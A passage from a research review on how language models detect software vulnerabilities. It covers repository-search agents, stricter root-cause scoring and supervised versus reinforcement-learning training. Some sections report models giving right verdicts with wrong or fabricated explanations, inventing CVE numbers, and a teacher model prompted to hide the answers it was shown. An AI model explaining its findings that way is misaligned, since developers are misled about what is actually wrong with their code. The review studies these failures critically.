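With the basic prompt, the agent does far better than fixed retrieval or giving the model only the function. With GPT-4o and the longer prompt, it leads fixed retrieval by only 0.1 points and the function alone by 1.3 points. The longer prompt and the agent's format both make the model reason in steps, so part of the agent's advantage may come from that reasoning and only part from the code it fetches.

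Tossing a coin for each function would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, and all of these scores are lower. This is mainly because the models tend to give both versions of a function the same label. In the function-only and fixed-retrieval tests, they called both versions vulnerable in roughly 40% to 95% of pairs.

The model must also be able to use the search tools. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, often failed to follow the agent's output format and labelled code safe by default. GPT-4o-mini followed the format, but with the basic prompt it made an average of 5.85 tool calls for a vulnerable function and only 1.79 for its fixed version.

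### One model to search and another to judge

Following calls does not always give a model enough context. CVE-2021-43781 is a flaw in a Python package for managing draft records. Its `publish` method never checks whether the user may publish the particular draft. The method looks protected because it first calls `require_permission(identity, "publish")`, but that call checks only whether the user may publish in general, and the package's default policy allows any user to do so.

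The best evidence of the mistake in `publish` is in neighbouring methods. Those that read, edit and delete drafts all add `record=draft` to the permission check, which ties the permission to the draft in question, and the fix does the same for `publish`. A person who suspected the check would look for similar ones nearby, but a program that collects context by following calls from `publish` would miss these methods because `publish` doesn't call them.

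*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) uses two agents. The Planner, a strong model, reads the function, forms a hypothesis about what could be wrong and asks for specific evidence, such as where the code validates an input. The Explorer, a smaller model that runs locally, searches the repository with four read-only tools and returns a structured summary. The Planner then revises its hypothesis and asks for more evidence or gives a verdict. A typical analysis takes about ten rounds. To call code vulnerable, the Planner must describe a plausible path from attacker-controlled input to a dangerous operation or a broken security rule.

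DREA was tested on its developers' own benchmark, RepoPairBench, which has 100 Python patch pairs from 48 CWE categories. Compared with the same model reading the function alone, DREA raised the number of pairs with both verdicts right from 19 to 42 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the Planner, from 26 to 34 with GLM-4.7 and from 21 to 30 with GPT-5.2.

A model can get more pairs right by chance if it stops giving both functions in a pair the same label. Subtracting the pairs in which both labels were wrong corrects for this, because a model that guesses gets as many pairs completely wrong as completely right. The result equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of fixed functions flagged. By this measure, DREA improved DeepSeek-V3.2 from 7 to 35, GLM-4.7 from 11 to 21 and GPT-5.2 from 17 to 25, although the two smaller gains are uncertain because there were only 100 pairs.

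To find the source of the improvement, Sun and Meng tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in two other setups. They gave it the whole file containing the function in one, and in the other they had it use the search tools itself, so that a single agent did both the searching and the judging. The last column shows how many tokens the paid model processed for each function.

| What DeepSeek-V3.2 worked with | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 100 | Fixed functions flagged, of 100 | Pairs right, of 100 | Paid tokens |
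|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 39 | 32 | 19 | 3,000 |
| Whole file | 57 | 41 | 26 | 20,000 |
| Search tools, one agent | 73 | 64 | 24 | 442,000 |
| DREA, two agents | 80 | 45 | 42 | 88,000 |

The single agent could read everything that DREA could, yet it did no better than the model with the whole file. It flagged most of the vulnerable functions, but also 64 of the 100 fixed ones. Sun and Meng think the large amount of raw code overloaded the agent, whereas DREA's Planner received only summaries. This is plausible, but DREA also adds a second model, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. They also ran the comparison with only one Planner.

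### Searching without a given function

JitVul and RepoPairBench specify which function the agent should judge, while *Antares* and *VulnGym* require it to find the relevant code. For *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 184 public security advisories about 23 popular open-source projects and described each vulnerability as one or more paths, 408 in total. A path starts at an entry point, where outside input can reach the program, and ends at a critical operation, where the vulnerability takes effect, such as an unsafe command or a place where a check is missing. Two reviewers verified each path independently, and a third settled disagreements.

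In the main task, the agent receives the repository and the advisory's title and description, so it knows what kind of flaw to look for. It succeeds if it locates both ends of a path, each in the right file and within five lines of the correct position. Three further tasks give the agent part of the answer to find out which step it fails at. The table gives the best result on the hard cases, in which the path has at least nine steps, among nine combinations of a model and an agent program.

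| What the agent receives | What it must find | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory text | Both ends of the path | 15.2% of paths |
| The critical operation | The entry point | 18.6% of entry points |
| The entry point | The critical operation | 30.2% of critical operations |
| Both ends | The steps between them | 54.0% of steps |

The best combination in the main task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the agent program OpenHands, found 7 of the 31 hard advisories. Even when given one end of the path, every combination usually failed to find the other. Entry points were harder to find than critical operations, and failures in the main task followed the same pattern. In 80 of the 347 failures, the agent located the critical operation but missed the entry point, while the reverse happened in 32. In another 93, it didn't reach the right file for either end. Missing the entry point is a serious weakness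 because without it, the agent hasn't shown that an outsider can exploit the flaw.

The scoring is strict, since an agent gets no credit for reporting a genuine path that is missing from the reference list. Ji and colleagues also tested only three models on these cases besides their Qwen series, none among the strongest closed models of 2026, so the results are more informative about small models. Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters found nothing on the medium and hard cases, and the 27-billion version found 4 of the 31 hard advisories. A small model without special training is therefore a poor choice for searching a repository, which is one reason to extract context for it in advance.

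### When context helps, and what it costs

Extra code helped most when the model reasoned about it in writing and when the code had been selected for a particular question. It did little for the small classifiers, for GPT-4o-mini with fixed retrieval, or for the single agent that read everything itself. The evidence conflicts on which types of flaw become easier to detect with extra code. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, the largest gain on PrimeVul was for permission and access control flaws, where accuracy rose from 52% to 79%. DREA did worst on improper access control, where it got at most 20% of pairs right. Neither result is conclusive, because both categories are small, the programming languages differ, and the 79% comes from a much larger model than the 52%.

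Searching a repository uses many tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the Planner, DREA processes about 1.4 million tokens per function, compared with an average input of 2,242 tokens in OpenVul. The local Explorer handles at least 93.7% of DREA's tokens, and Sun and Meng estimate that this cuts the bill for the paid model by a factor of 16 to 48. Their estimate assumes that the paid model would otherwise process all of the Explorer's tokens. However, the single agent they ran used only five times as many paid tokens as DREA, and neither figure includes the cost of running the Explorer.

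Reinforcement learning multiplies this token use. One pass over ContextVul's training set with eight rollouts per sample requires about 126,000 answers. If the inputs were of OpenVul's average length, they would total roughly 280 million tokens. If every rollout were a search as long as DREA's, the total would exceed 170 billion tokens. *Antares* trained small models to search, but *VULPO* and *From SFT to RL* extract the context once and reuse it.

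DREA with DeepSeek-V3.2 used more tokens when it missed a vulnerable function (1.7 million on average) than when it flagged one (1.2 million). Difficult cases probably take longer whatever the method, so shorter searches wouldn't necessarily be better. But the difference does suggest that the model often fails to draw the right conclusion from code it has already read.

Sun and Meng found further evidence of this when they used GPT-4.1 to compare the models' explanations with the CVE records and patches. Given only the function, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 39 of the 100 vulnerable functions and correctly explained the documented flaw in 23. With DREA, it flagged 80 but correctly explained only 36. DREA raised the number of correct explanations from 31 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 29 to 32 for GLM-4.7. For all three models, searching the repository added fewer correct explanations than correct verdicts.

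## What should count as a correct detection?

DREA's detection rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 falls from 80% to 36% when a detection must include a correct explanation. *From SFT to RL* compares three standards for a correct detection, each with rules for the code before and after a patch.

| Standard | An answer on vulnerable code is right if it | An answer on patched code is right if it |
|---|---|---|
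| Verdict | calls the code vulnerable | calls the code safe |
| CWE | names the recorded category | calls the code safe or names only other categories |
| Root cause | explains the flaw that the CVE record and patch describe | calls the code safe or reports only other flaws |

The standards give different results for `make_buffer`, a function that crashes when `malloc` fails. An answer that labels it vulnerable because `memset` writes past the end of the block meets only the first standard, since the block is exactly as long as the write. An answer that reports a null pointer dereference but attributes it to callers not checking the returned pointer also meets the second, because the category is right. It fails the third because the program crashes before `make_buffer` returns. To meet the third standard, an answer has to explain that `malloc` can return NULL and that `memset` then writes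 through that pointer.

An answer can also meet the third standard and fail the second. A model might explain the missing check correctly but label it CWE-252 (unchecked return value) when the recorded category is CWE-476. *VULPO* appears to accept only an exact match, while *From SFT to RL* also accepts a direct parent or child of the recorded category. This answer would fail under both rules because neither category is the parent of the other.

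### How results shrink under stricter standards

*VULPO* applied the three standards to 6,560 answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large open reasoning model, and *From SFT to RL* applied them to 400 random answers from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The last three rows of the table come from percentages in the two papers, so their DeepSeek figures are approximate.

| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
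| Answers analysed | 6,560 | 400 |
| Vulnerable code called vulnerable | 5,527 | 138 |
| Right CWE | 1,907 | 16 |
| Right CWE and right root cause | 1,634 | 7 |
| Wrong CWE but right root cause | 272 | 8 |
| Right root cause in total | 1,906 | 15 |

When DeepSeek-R1 correctly called code vulnerable, it gave the right root cause about 34% of the time, compared with 11% for Qwen3-4B. Scoring only the verdicts would therefore make both models look far better at finding flaws than they are.

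For both models, about as many answers had the right CWE category as had the right root cause, but the two sets of answers differ. About 270 of DeepSeek-R1's answers had the right category but the wrong root cause, and about as many had the right root cause but the wrong category. These errors happen to cancel out in the total, so CWE matching might give a reasonable average score. But it's a poor basis for a training reward, because reinforcement learning scores each answer separately. Qwen3-4B named the right category in 16 answers, nine of which gave an unrelated explanation, and a reward for the category would have reinforced all nine.

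Conventional static analysers lose even more of their detections under the strictest standard. On the 984 vulnerable samples in *VULPO*'s test set, Flawfinder flagged 204 but identified the root cause in only 16. It searches for risky library functions such as `memcpy`, which often appear in safe code too. Cppcheck flagged 63 and identified the root cause in one. CodeQL flagged only six, but it normally relies on a complete build of the project, so this test is a poor measure of how well it works in ordinary use.

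### Scoring both halves of a patch pair

A model that gives the right root cause for vulnerable code may report the same flaw after developers have fixed it. To catch this, researchers score the two answers for a patch pair together. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Both right:** the model finds the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the patched version doesn't have it.
- **Both flagged:** it reports the flaw in both versions.
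- **Both cleared:** it reports the flaw in neither.
- **Reversed:** it misses the flaw in the vulnerable version and reports it in the patched one.

Language models give different answers when sampled repeatedly, so *VULPO* and *From SFT to RL* sample eight answer pairs for each patch pair and calculate two scores:

P-Pass@1 = answer pairs that are both right / all answer pairs

P-Pass@8 = patch pairs with at least one answer pair that is both right / all patch pairs

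The table below uses invented results for four patch pairs.

| Patch pair | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |

Seven of the 32 answer pairs are right, so P-Pass@1 is 22%. The model got A and B right at least once each, so P-Pass@8 is 50%. B counts as much as A in P-Pass@8, even though the model got B right in only one of eight attempts. P-Pass@8 therefore measures what the model can sometimes do. Someone using the model would not know which of the eight answers to trust, so P-Pass@1 is closer to what they would experience.

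P-Pass@8 also needs a strict standard to be meaningful. If only verdicts counted, a model that tossed a coin for each version would get at least one of eight answer pairs right 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). Under the root-cause standard, a model that guesses at random will rarely name the right flaw.

F1 can reward a model that does not distinguish the two versions at all. On sample-level answers, the formula is:

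F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of vulnerable samples flagged, FP the number of patched samples flagged, and FN the number of vulnerable samples missed. A model that answers "vulnerable" to everything in 100 patch pairs flags all 100 vulnerable versions and all 100 patched ones, so its F1 is 200/300, or 67%, but it gets no pairs right. Coin tossing has a lower F1, about 50%, but gets a quarter of the pairs right. This is why Yildiz and colleagues warn that a higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean that a method recognises vulnerabilities better.

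The next table gives the paired results under the root-cause standard on *VULPO*'s test set for the two general models, which had no security training.

| Model | Both right (P-Pass@1) | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | P-Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 1.2% | 87.6% | 3.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21.6% | 3.5% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 42.0% |

Under the root-cause standard, a pair counts as "both cleared" even if the model reports some other flaw in each version. The high "both cleared" figures therefore don't mean that these models are cautious. In the earlier analysis, DeepSeek-R1 called at least 84% of the vulnerable samples vulnerable.

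### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A wrong explanation can lead a developer to fix the wrong line. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function, `get_conn_text`, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified as vulnerable. The model's explanation was that a call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer, didn't check the buffer's size. The real flaw is an earlier call to `strncpy`, which the model described as "good practice" but which reads past the end of its source. A developer who followed this report would probably change `sprintf` and leave the vulnerability in place.

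To measure how often this happens, the researchers needed reference explanations. CVE descriptions are often too brief, so they gave GPT-5 the description together with the patch, commit message, bug reports and developers' discussions, including any screenshots. GPT-5 combined these into an account of what triggers each flaw and how the trigger leads to the unsafe operation. It marked 94 cases as having conflicting or insufficient evidence. Two of the researchers reviewed these, resolved 14 and discarded the other 80, which left 4,998 CVEs in 149 CWE categories. They also worked out the root causes of 100 randomly chosen cases without seeing GPT-5's accounts, and their conclusions matched GPT-5's in all 100.

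The test used only the 114 CVEs that people had checked, with both the vulnerable and the patched version of each. Ten models, from the small Llama 3.2 to Grok-4, analyzed each version under two prompts, one of which specified the CWE category to look for. GPT-5 compared each of the 4,560 explanations with the reference. It accepted differences in wording, but rejected explanations that were generic or based on a different variable, path or check.

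The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, but 725 of these (30.3%) had the wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the vulnerability category. Naming the category helped most with null pointer dereferences, where the share of all answers with a wrong explanation fell from 72.5% to 52.0%. For integer overflows, that share was 55.8% with either prompt.

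For vulnerable code alone, the share is probably higher than 30.3%, because the 2,394 verdicts include patched code that the models correctly called safe, and the scoring rules don't require a matching explanation for those. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right root cause for under 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct flags had the wrong root cause. In *VULPO*, the figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about 66%.

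Each of the ten models explained both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of patch pairs. The remaining pairs include some in which the model never identified the vulnerability, so the result doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model that identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time.

The researchers read 400 explanations closely and sorted the errors into 12 types:

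| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining code that is irrelevant to the flaw |
| Reading the code | Misunderstanding how data moves, which branches run, what happens within a function, or how functions interact |
| Drawing conclusions | Ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, starting from a false assumption, or contradicting itself |
| Generating text | Inventing details, building elaborate attacks from weak clues, or adding repetitive filler |

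GPT-5 then applied these categories to all 2,846 wrong explanations, including those that came with wrong verdicts. Errors in reading code and errors in drawing conclusions were the most common for every model, and they often occurred together. For example, a model might misread a condition and then base a false causal claim on that misreading. Invented details were less common, so checking that every variable in an explanation exists would miss most of the errors.

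A second experiment tested whether explanations stay correct after superficial changes to the code. The researchers took 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of deliberately flawed code, and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then made changes such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs, while leaving the lines that cause the flaw untouched. They checked that every altered program compiled and behaved as before.

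Reasoning F1, which counts a flag with the wrong explanation as a missed vulnerability, fell by an average of 26.7 percentage points with the basic prompt and 14.5 points when the prompt named the category. Grok-4's score fell from 69.2% to 23.6% with the basic prompt, while the score of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell only from 89.1% to 72.1%. This is good evidence that many correct explanations depend on how code looks, but weaker evidence about why, because the models may have seen the original Juliet programs in training and the extra code also makes the programs harder to read.

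Models that can search the repository may do better. In a separate test on 114 samples from SVEN, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex had reasoning F1 scores of 78.5% and 81.4%. Without an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 69.6% and 74.6%, depending on the prompt. Lu and colleagues call the agent test exploratory, and it doesn't separate the effect of searching from the effect of the underlying model.

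### Checking an explanation without a reference answer

New code has no CVE record or patch to compare a model's explanation with. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a tool that compares the explanation with the code and looks for contradictions within the explanation.

The paper's main example is a function that removes an entry from a cache, frees the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log. Reading the name from freed memory is a use after free. A model correctly labelled the function vulnerable and gave the right category, but its explanation wrongly identified an earlier call, `cache_remove`, as the one that freed the entry. The explanation relied on a comment saying that the call "removes entry", but `cache_remove` only deletes a key from an index.

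VERA makes such claims easier to check by requiring the model to fill in a form with four parts:

1. The relevant variables and memory operations, with the state of each variable at the start.
2. Each change of state, in order, on every path through the function.
3. A finding for each type of flaw.
4. The final verdict.

For memory flaws, the possible states are null, allocated and freed. A use after free is any access to freed memory, and a double free is an attempt to free it again. VERA runs eight checks on the completed form. Ordinary code performs most of them, for example by parsing the function and confirming that the form lists every memory operation. A language model checks for unsupported assumptions and for aliases, which are different pointers to the same memory. The model also helps check that the verdict follows from the analysis.

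To test VERA, Hu and colleagues inserted known errors into completed forms. VERA caught all the errors in path labels, changes of state and final verdicts, and raised few false alarms. It caught 53% to 68% of the errors in the list of variables and operations, depending on the type of flaw. The check for unsupported assumptions was much weaker, catching 20% to 55% with GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The inserted errors may favour VERA, because they came from the same list of failures that the checks target.

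The researchers then ran VERA on real answers from six models, covering five kinds of memory and resource flaws. They left out the two checks that rely mainly on a language model. The table shows the share of answers that failed each remaining check, but omits the check for code that never runs, which almost no answer failed.

| Check | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations are complete and accurate | 51% | 48% |
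| Every path mentioned is defined | 23% | 22% |
| The analysis leaves out no operations | 31% | 31% |
| Changes of state are valid | 39% | 39% |
| The verdict agrees with the analysis | 64% | 59% |

Answers with correct verdicts failed the checks about as often as those with incorrect ones, so a correct verdict is almost no evidence that the form is sound. These failure rates probably overstate how often an explanation would mislead a developer, because omitting any memory operation counts as an error, even one unrelated to the flaw. But a form can also pass every check and still describe the wrong vulnerability.

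The models often made the same mistakes on code before and after it was fixed. In 32% of 777 patch pairs, the forms for the two versions failed the same checks. All six models also wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, and VERA found errors in 98% of those analyses. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models react to code that looks dangerous and then construct an explanation for it.

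Their best-known figure, that an ordinary LLM judge missed 87% of the reasoning errors VERA found, needs more caution because it counts everything VERA flagged as a real error. The judge also read free-form explanations while VERA checked the forms, so the two assessed different answers. The figure is better understood as a measure of how often the two methods disagree.

A smaller audit by two security experts provides more direct evidence. They read free-form explanations from four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, for 64 patch pairs with use-after-free flaws. The verdicts were 46% to 60% accurate, but the models named the right category for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Between 19% and 34% of the answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided. For example, Sonnet 5 called a Linux function safe on the grounds that the kernel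 always passes it a valid argument. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts had fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the audit's results don't support that figure.

### Flaws that nobody has recorded

A CVE record covers only one flaw. If a model examines the repaired version of `make_buffer` and reports a different problem, such as an integer overflow in a caller, the record can't show whether the model is right.

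If a model examines the patched code and reports a flaw other than the one the developers fixed, both *VULPO* and *From SFT to RL* count the answer as a correct clearance. They count the same report on the vulnerable version as a miss. Li and colleagues acknowledge in *From SFT to RL* that this rule gives an upper bound on precision, the share of a model's reports that are right.

The effect could be large. Under this rule, DeepSeek-R1 raised false alarms on only 9% of the patched samples. But in the earlier analysis, it flagged at least 84% of the vulnerable samples and usually named the wrong root cause. The two versions of each function are nearly identical, so it probably reported unrelated flaws in many of the patched samples too. A developer would have to investigate each of those reports, even though the rule counts them as correct.

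Lu and colleagues state a similar rule, under which a "vulnerable" verdict on patched code can count as correct if the explanation leaves out the repaired flaw or recognises the fix, but their scoring was much stricter in practice. Of the 2,166 wrong verdicts in their test, GPT-5 marked only 45 explanations as matching the reference, so at most 45 answers can have benefited from the rule. The two groups' false-alarm rates are therefore not comparable.

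About half of Creed's first findings that didn't match the known vulnerability described another real flaw, so counting them all as correct or all as false alarms would have misjudged about half of them. Telling which are correct requires an expert or a test that triggers the reported flaw, and neither *VULPO* nor *From SFT to RL* used one to check reports of other flaws.

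## What does reinforcement learning add to supervised training?

Without security training, Qwen3-4B correctly judges both the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code in 7.5% of attempts, when a detection counts only if it identifies the root cause. Supervised fine-tuning doubles that score, and adding reinforcement learning brings it to three times the original. The size of both gains depends on how researchers produce the example answers for fine-tuning, when they stop the supervised stage and what they reward during reinforcement learning.

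### One training run

*From SFT to RL* and *VULPO* train the same base model in nearly the same way. The finished models are OpenVul, which shares its name with the dataset, and VULPO-4B. Each run has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the teacher model, analyses every training sample eight times. It sees only the code and its context.
2. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge, keeps only the analyses that meet the root-cause standard. A sample with no acceptable analysis is left out of the next step.
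3. Qwen3-4B learns to imitate the remaining analyses. One pass through them is called an epoch, and VULPO-4B gets three.
4. Qwen3-4B then practises with GRPO, writing eight rollouts per sample for the judge to score.

The last step, reinforcement learning with GRPO, takes far more compute than the earlier ones. *From SFT to RL* used about 16 GPU-hours to train all its supervised and preference-optimised models, and about 384 for GRPO. The judge must also grade every rollout.

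GRPO can use samples that the supervised stage could not, because it needs no example answer. It can learn from any sample on which some of Qwen3-4B's answers are better than others. The supervised examples probably overrepresent the easier flaws, since DeepSeek-R1 explained the recorded flaw in only 25% of its answers about vulnerable code on the test set.

### Two ways to produce example answers

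Steps 1 and 2 are a form of rejection sampling, which means generating many answers without help and keeping the correct ones. Its main drawback is that it produces no examples for the hardest samples. Rationalisation avoids this by showing the teacher the correct answer first and asking for an analysis that leads to it.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods in *From SFT to RL*. For rationalisation, they gave the teacher the code's status, its CWE number, the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. They prompted the teacher to simulate a "blind audit" and never mention this material in its final output.

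The model trained on rejection-sampled answers scored about three times as high on P-Pass@1 as the model trained on rationalised ones (201.7% higher). If the better model is the supervised one that scores 15.0% in the results below, the other scored about 5%, which is lower than Qwen3-4B's score before training.

When tested on new code, the model trained on rationalised answers invented CVE numbers and vulnerability types that had no basis in the input. Training by imitation makes every token of an example more probable, even a number such as CVE-2025-21982, which can't be worked out from the code of a pin driver. The model therefore learns to put a CVE number at a certain point in an analysis, whether or not it can determine the right one.

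Some of these leaked details came from the teacher's thinking, which the student also imitated. Li and colleagues removed the thinking and retrained the student on only the final answers, which didn't contain the confidential material. P-Pass@1 rose by 37% but stayed far below the score from rejection sampling. The leaked details therefore seem to explain only part of the failure, although removing the thinking also removed the student's examples of how to reason.

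Another likely cause is that a teacher model that is given the answer doesn't have to search for it. In `make_buffer`, the teacher can go straight to the missing NULL check without checking whether `memset` writes past the end of the block. A student that imitates this analysis gets no practice in ruling out other explanations, which it will have to do on unfamiliar code.

The comparison used one teacher and one prompt, so it doesn't prove that rationalisation always fails. Li and colleagues suggest that a second model could remove the leaked information from the examples, but did not test this.

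### How long should the supervised stage last?

Li and colleagues also ran DPO, ORPO and GRPO on versions of the model that had received different amounts of supervised training. The table shows relative changes.

| Method | Answers it learns from | Effect of more supervised training on P-Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs sampled once from the supervised model | 34.9% higher after five epochs than after one |
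| ORPO | Pairs usually written by a teacher | 14.5% higher after five epochs than after one |
| GRPO | New rollouts from the current model | 9.1% lower after five epochs than after three |

After one epoch, ORPO scored higher than DPO, but DPO overtook it as supervised training continued. DPO probably benefits most from further supervised training because its training pairs come from the supervised model, so a better model produces better pairs.

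GRPO also needs some supervised training, and did much worse without any. When the reward is just right or wrong, the model learns from a group of eight rollouts only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a sample 1% of the time, about 8% of its groups are mixed. The share rises to 34% at a success rate of 5%, and to 83% at 20%. A short supervised stage can raise the success rate and so make many more samples useful.

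Too much supervised training seems to have the opposite effect by making the rollouts too similar, so all eight may leave out the same possibility. In CVE-2024-46769, for example, another Linux flaw, a driver doesn't check the result of `devm_kasprintf()`. The GRPO model that started from three epochs of supervised training considered that the memory allocation might fail and found the flaw, while the one that started from five epochs missed it.

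A single example is weak evidence, but P-Pass@8 also fell sharply after five epochs, which would happen if the model were trying fewer different analyses. *VULPO* found the same pattern with a different reward. One to three epochs worked well, and further training lowered the final score, especially P-Pass@8. So the supervised model with the highest score is not necessarily the best starting point for GRPO.

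### Choosing and ordering the samples

GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rollouts for a sample earn the same reward, so it seems sensible to remove samples that are too easy or too hard. Li and colleagues had the supervised model answer each patch pair in the training set eight times, then removed those for which none or all of the eight answer pairs were right.

They also tried two ways of ordering the remaining samples. Curriculum learning sorts them from easy to hard. Paired scheduling keeps roughly the same order but puts both halves of a patch pair in the same batch, the set of samples used for one update. The table gives the resulting P-Pass@1 scores.

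| Training samples | Random order | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, with pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.77% | 18.78% | 18.90% |
| Very easy and very hard pairs removed | 16.02% | 15.71% | 17.07% |

With random ordering, filtering lowered the score by about 15%. Most of the training pairs were very hard for the model, so the filter removed a lot of data, some of which was probably still useful. If the model gets a pair right 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of getting it wrong in all of eight attempts. The model also improves during training, so it may later solve pairs it could not solve at the start.

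The filter also doesn't match how GRPO calculates advantages. It checks whether both halves of a pair are right in the same attempt, while GRPO compares rollouts for each half separately. Suppose the model is right about the vulnerable half only in attempts 1 to 3 and about the patched half only in attempts 4 to 8. No attempt gets both halves right, so the filter removes the pair, even though each half has a useful mix of rewards.

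Sorting from easy to hard didn't help either. It fills the later batches with samples on which almost every rollout fails, which leaves the model little to learn from. Keeping pairs together raised the score on the filtered data, possibly because the model could learn from the code before and after a small change at once. On the full data, it improved the score by only 0.13 points over random order, and P-Pass@8 fell from 42.4% to 41.3%. The paper's conclusion that pairing consistently helps is therefore too strong, particularly as the table has only one score for each setting.

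Filtering may still be worthwhile when computing time is limited. Even the model trained on the filtered data in random order scored 15.7% higher than the model it started from.

### What each stage contributed

The two papers report identical scores for every model they both test, so the table below combines their results. MARCO, another team's method that Li and colleagues reproduced on Qwen3-4B, uses GRPO with a reward based mainly on the verdict. The last two columns are calculated from the papers' paired results and use the root-cause standard.

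| Model | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 | Recorded flaw found in vulnerable code | Repaired flaw reported in patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.5% | 22.2% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 34.6% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 15.1% | 36.2% | 18.1% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.9% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 7.0% |
| MARCO | 11.5% | 27.5% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| OpenVul | 21.1% | 47.0% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
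| VULPO-4B | 22.6% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21.6% | 42.0% | 25.0% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.5% | 42.1% | 26.1% | 5.5% |

Supervised training raised P-Pass@1 by 7.5 points, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which produced VULPO-4B, raised it by another 7.6. Each stage accounts for about half of the improvement. However, GRPO used far more computing time and received the judge's feedback on every sample, so the two gains didn't come from equal resources.

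DPO is a better comparison for measuring the value of fresh rollouts, since the same judge selects its training pairs. It reached 16.9%. GRPO reached 18.8% in the experiment on ordering samples, which appears to have used a simple reward for identifying the correct root cause. OpenVul, which used a more detailed reward, reached 21.1%. Learning from new rollouts therefore seems to add about two points, and the more detailed reward about two more. MARCO scored lower than supervised training alone, so GRPO doesn't guarantee an improvement.

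VULPO-4B's biggest advantage is on P-Pass@8, where it beats DeepSeek-V3.1 by almost 12 points. It solved many patch pairs that the supervised model got wrong in all eight attempts, so GRPO did more than make the model repeat its usual correct answers.

VULPO-4B and DeepSeek-V3.1 are effectively tied on P-Pass@1, where the 0.1-point difference amounts to about eight of 7,880 answer pairs. VULPO-4B found the recorded flaw slightly more often, but it was also twice as likely to report that flaw after developers had repaired it. Reinforcement learning also increased reports of repaired flaws, from 5.4% with supervised training to 11.6%. VULPO-4B is strong for its size, but these results don't establish that it is a better detector than DeepSeek-V3.1.

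### R2Vul, ReVD and VulnLLM-R in their own papers

*VULPO* also tested three specialised detectors from other teams, and all of them scored below the untrained Qwen3-4B. The released version of R2Vul scored 3.8% on P-Pass@1, and a version retrained on Qwen3-4B scored 5.4%. ReVD scored 4.6% and VulnLLM-R 5.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the first two results to rationalisation. However, they had to reproduce ReVD as best they could because its public code was incomplete and its developers didn't reply. They also gave the released models different inputs and scored them more strictly than the models' developers had.

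*R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on more than 18,000 functions in C, C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. For each function, a teacher model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote one analysis based on the correct label and another based on the opposite label. The student models learned with ORPO to prefer the analysis with the correct label. The paper calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but the pairs are fixed in advance and the students never learn from their own answers.

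R2Vul did better than supervised training in its own tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 70.8% to 76.8% on C and from 72.7% to 79.4% on Python, with gains in the other three languages. In a separate test on Java functions whose CVEs were not in the training data, it flagged 50 of 53 vulnerable functions, compared with 47 for the supervised model.

These tests score only the verdict on a single function. Always answering "vulnerable" would earn an F1 score of about 67% on the balanced test set. The safe functions are also mostly unrelated to the vulnerable ones, which makes them easier to tell apart than a vulnerable function and its patched version. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that a model trained on one of these tasks can do poorly on the other. After training on vulnerable and ordinary functions without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B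 wrongly flagged 94% of patched functions as vulnerable. Training with written reasoning lowered this to 65%, but the models trained that way also tended to miss more real vulnerabilities.

R2Vul's training method also helps explain its low score under the root-cause standard. Every rejected analysis in its training data has the wrong verdict, so the model never learns to reject an analysis that has the correct verdict but a wrong explanation. The teacher model is also prompted to relate its analysis to the CVE record, and in one example its analysis includes the identifier CVE-2023-1786, which a student model couldn't infer from the code.

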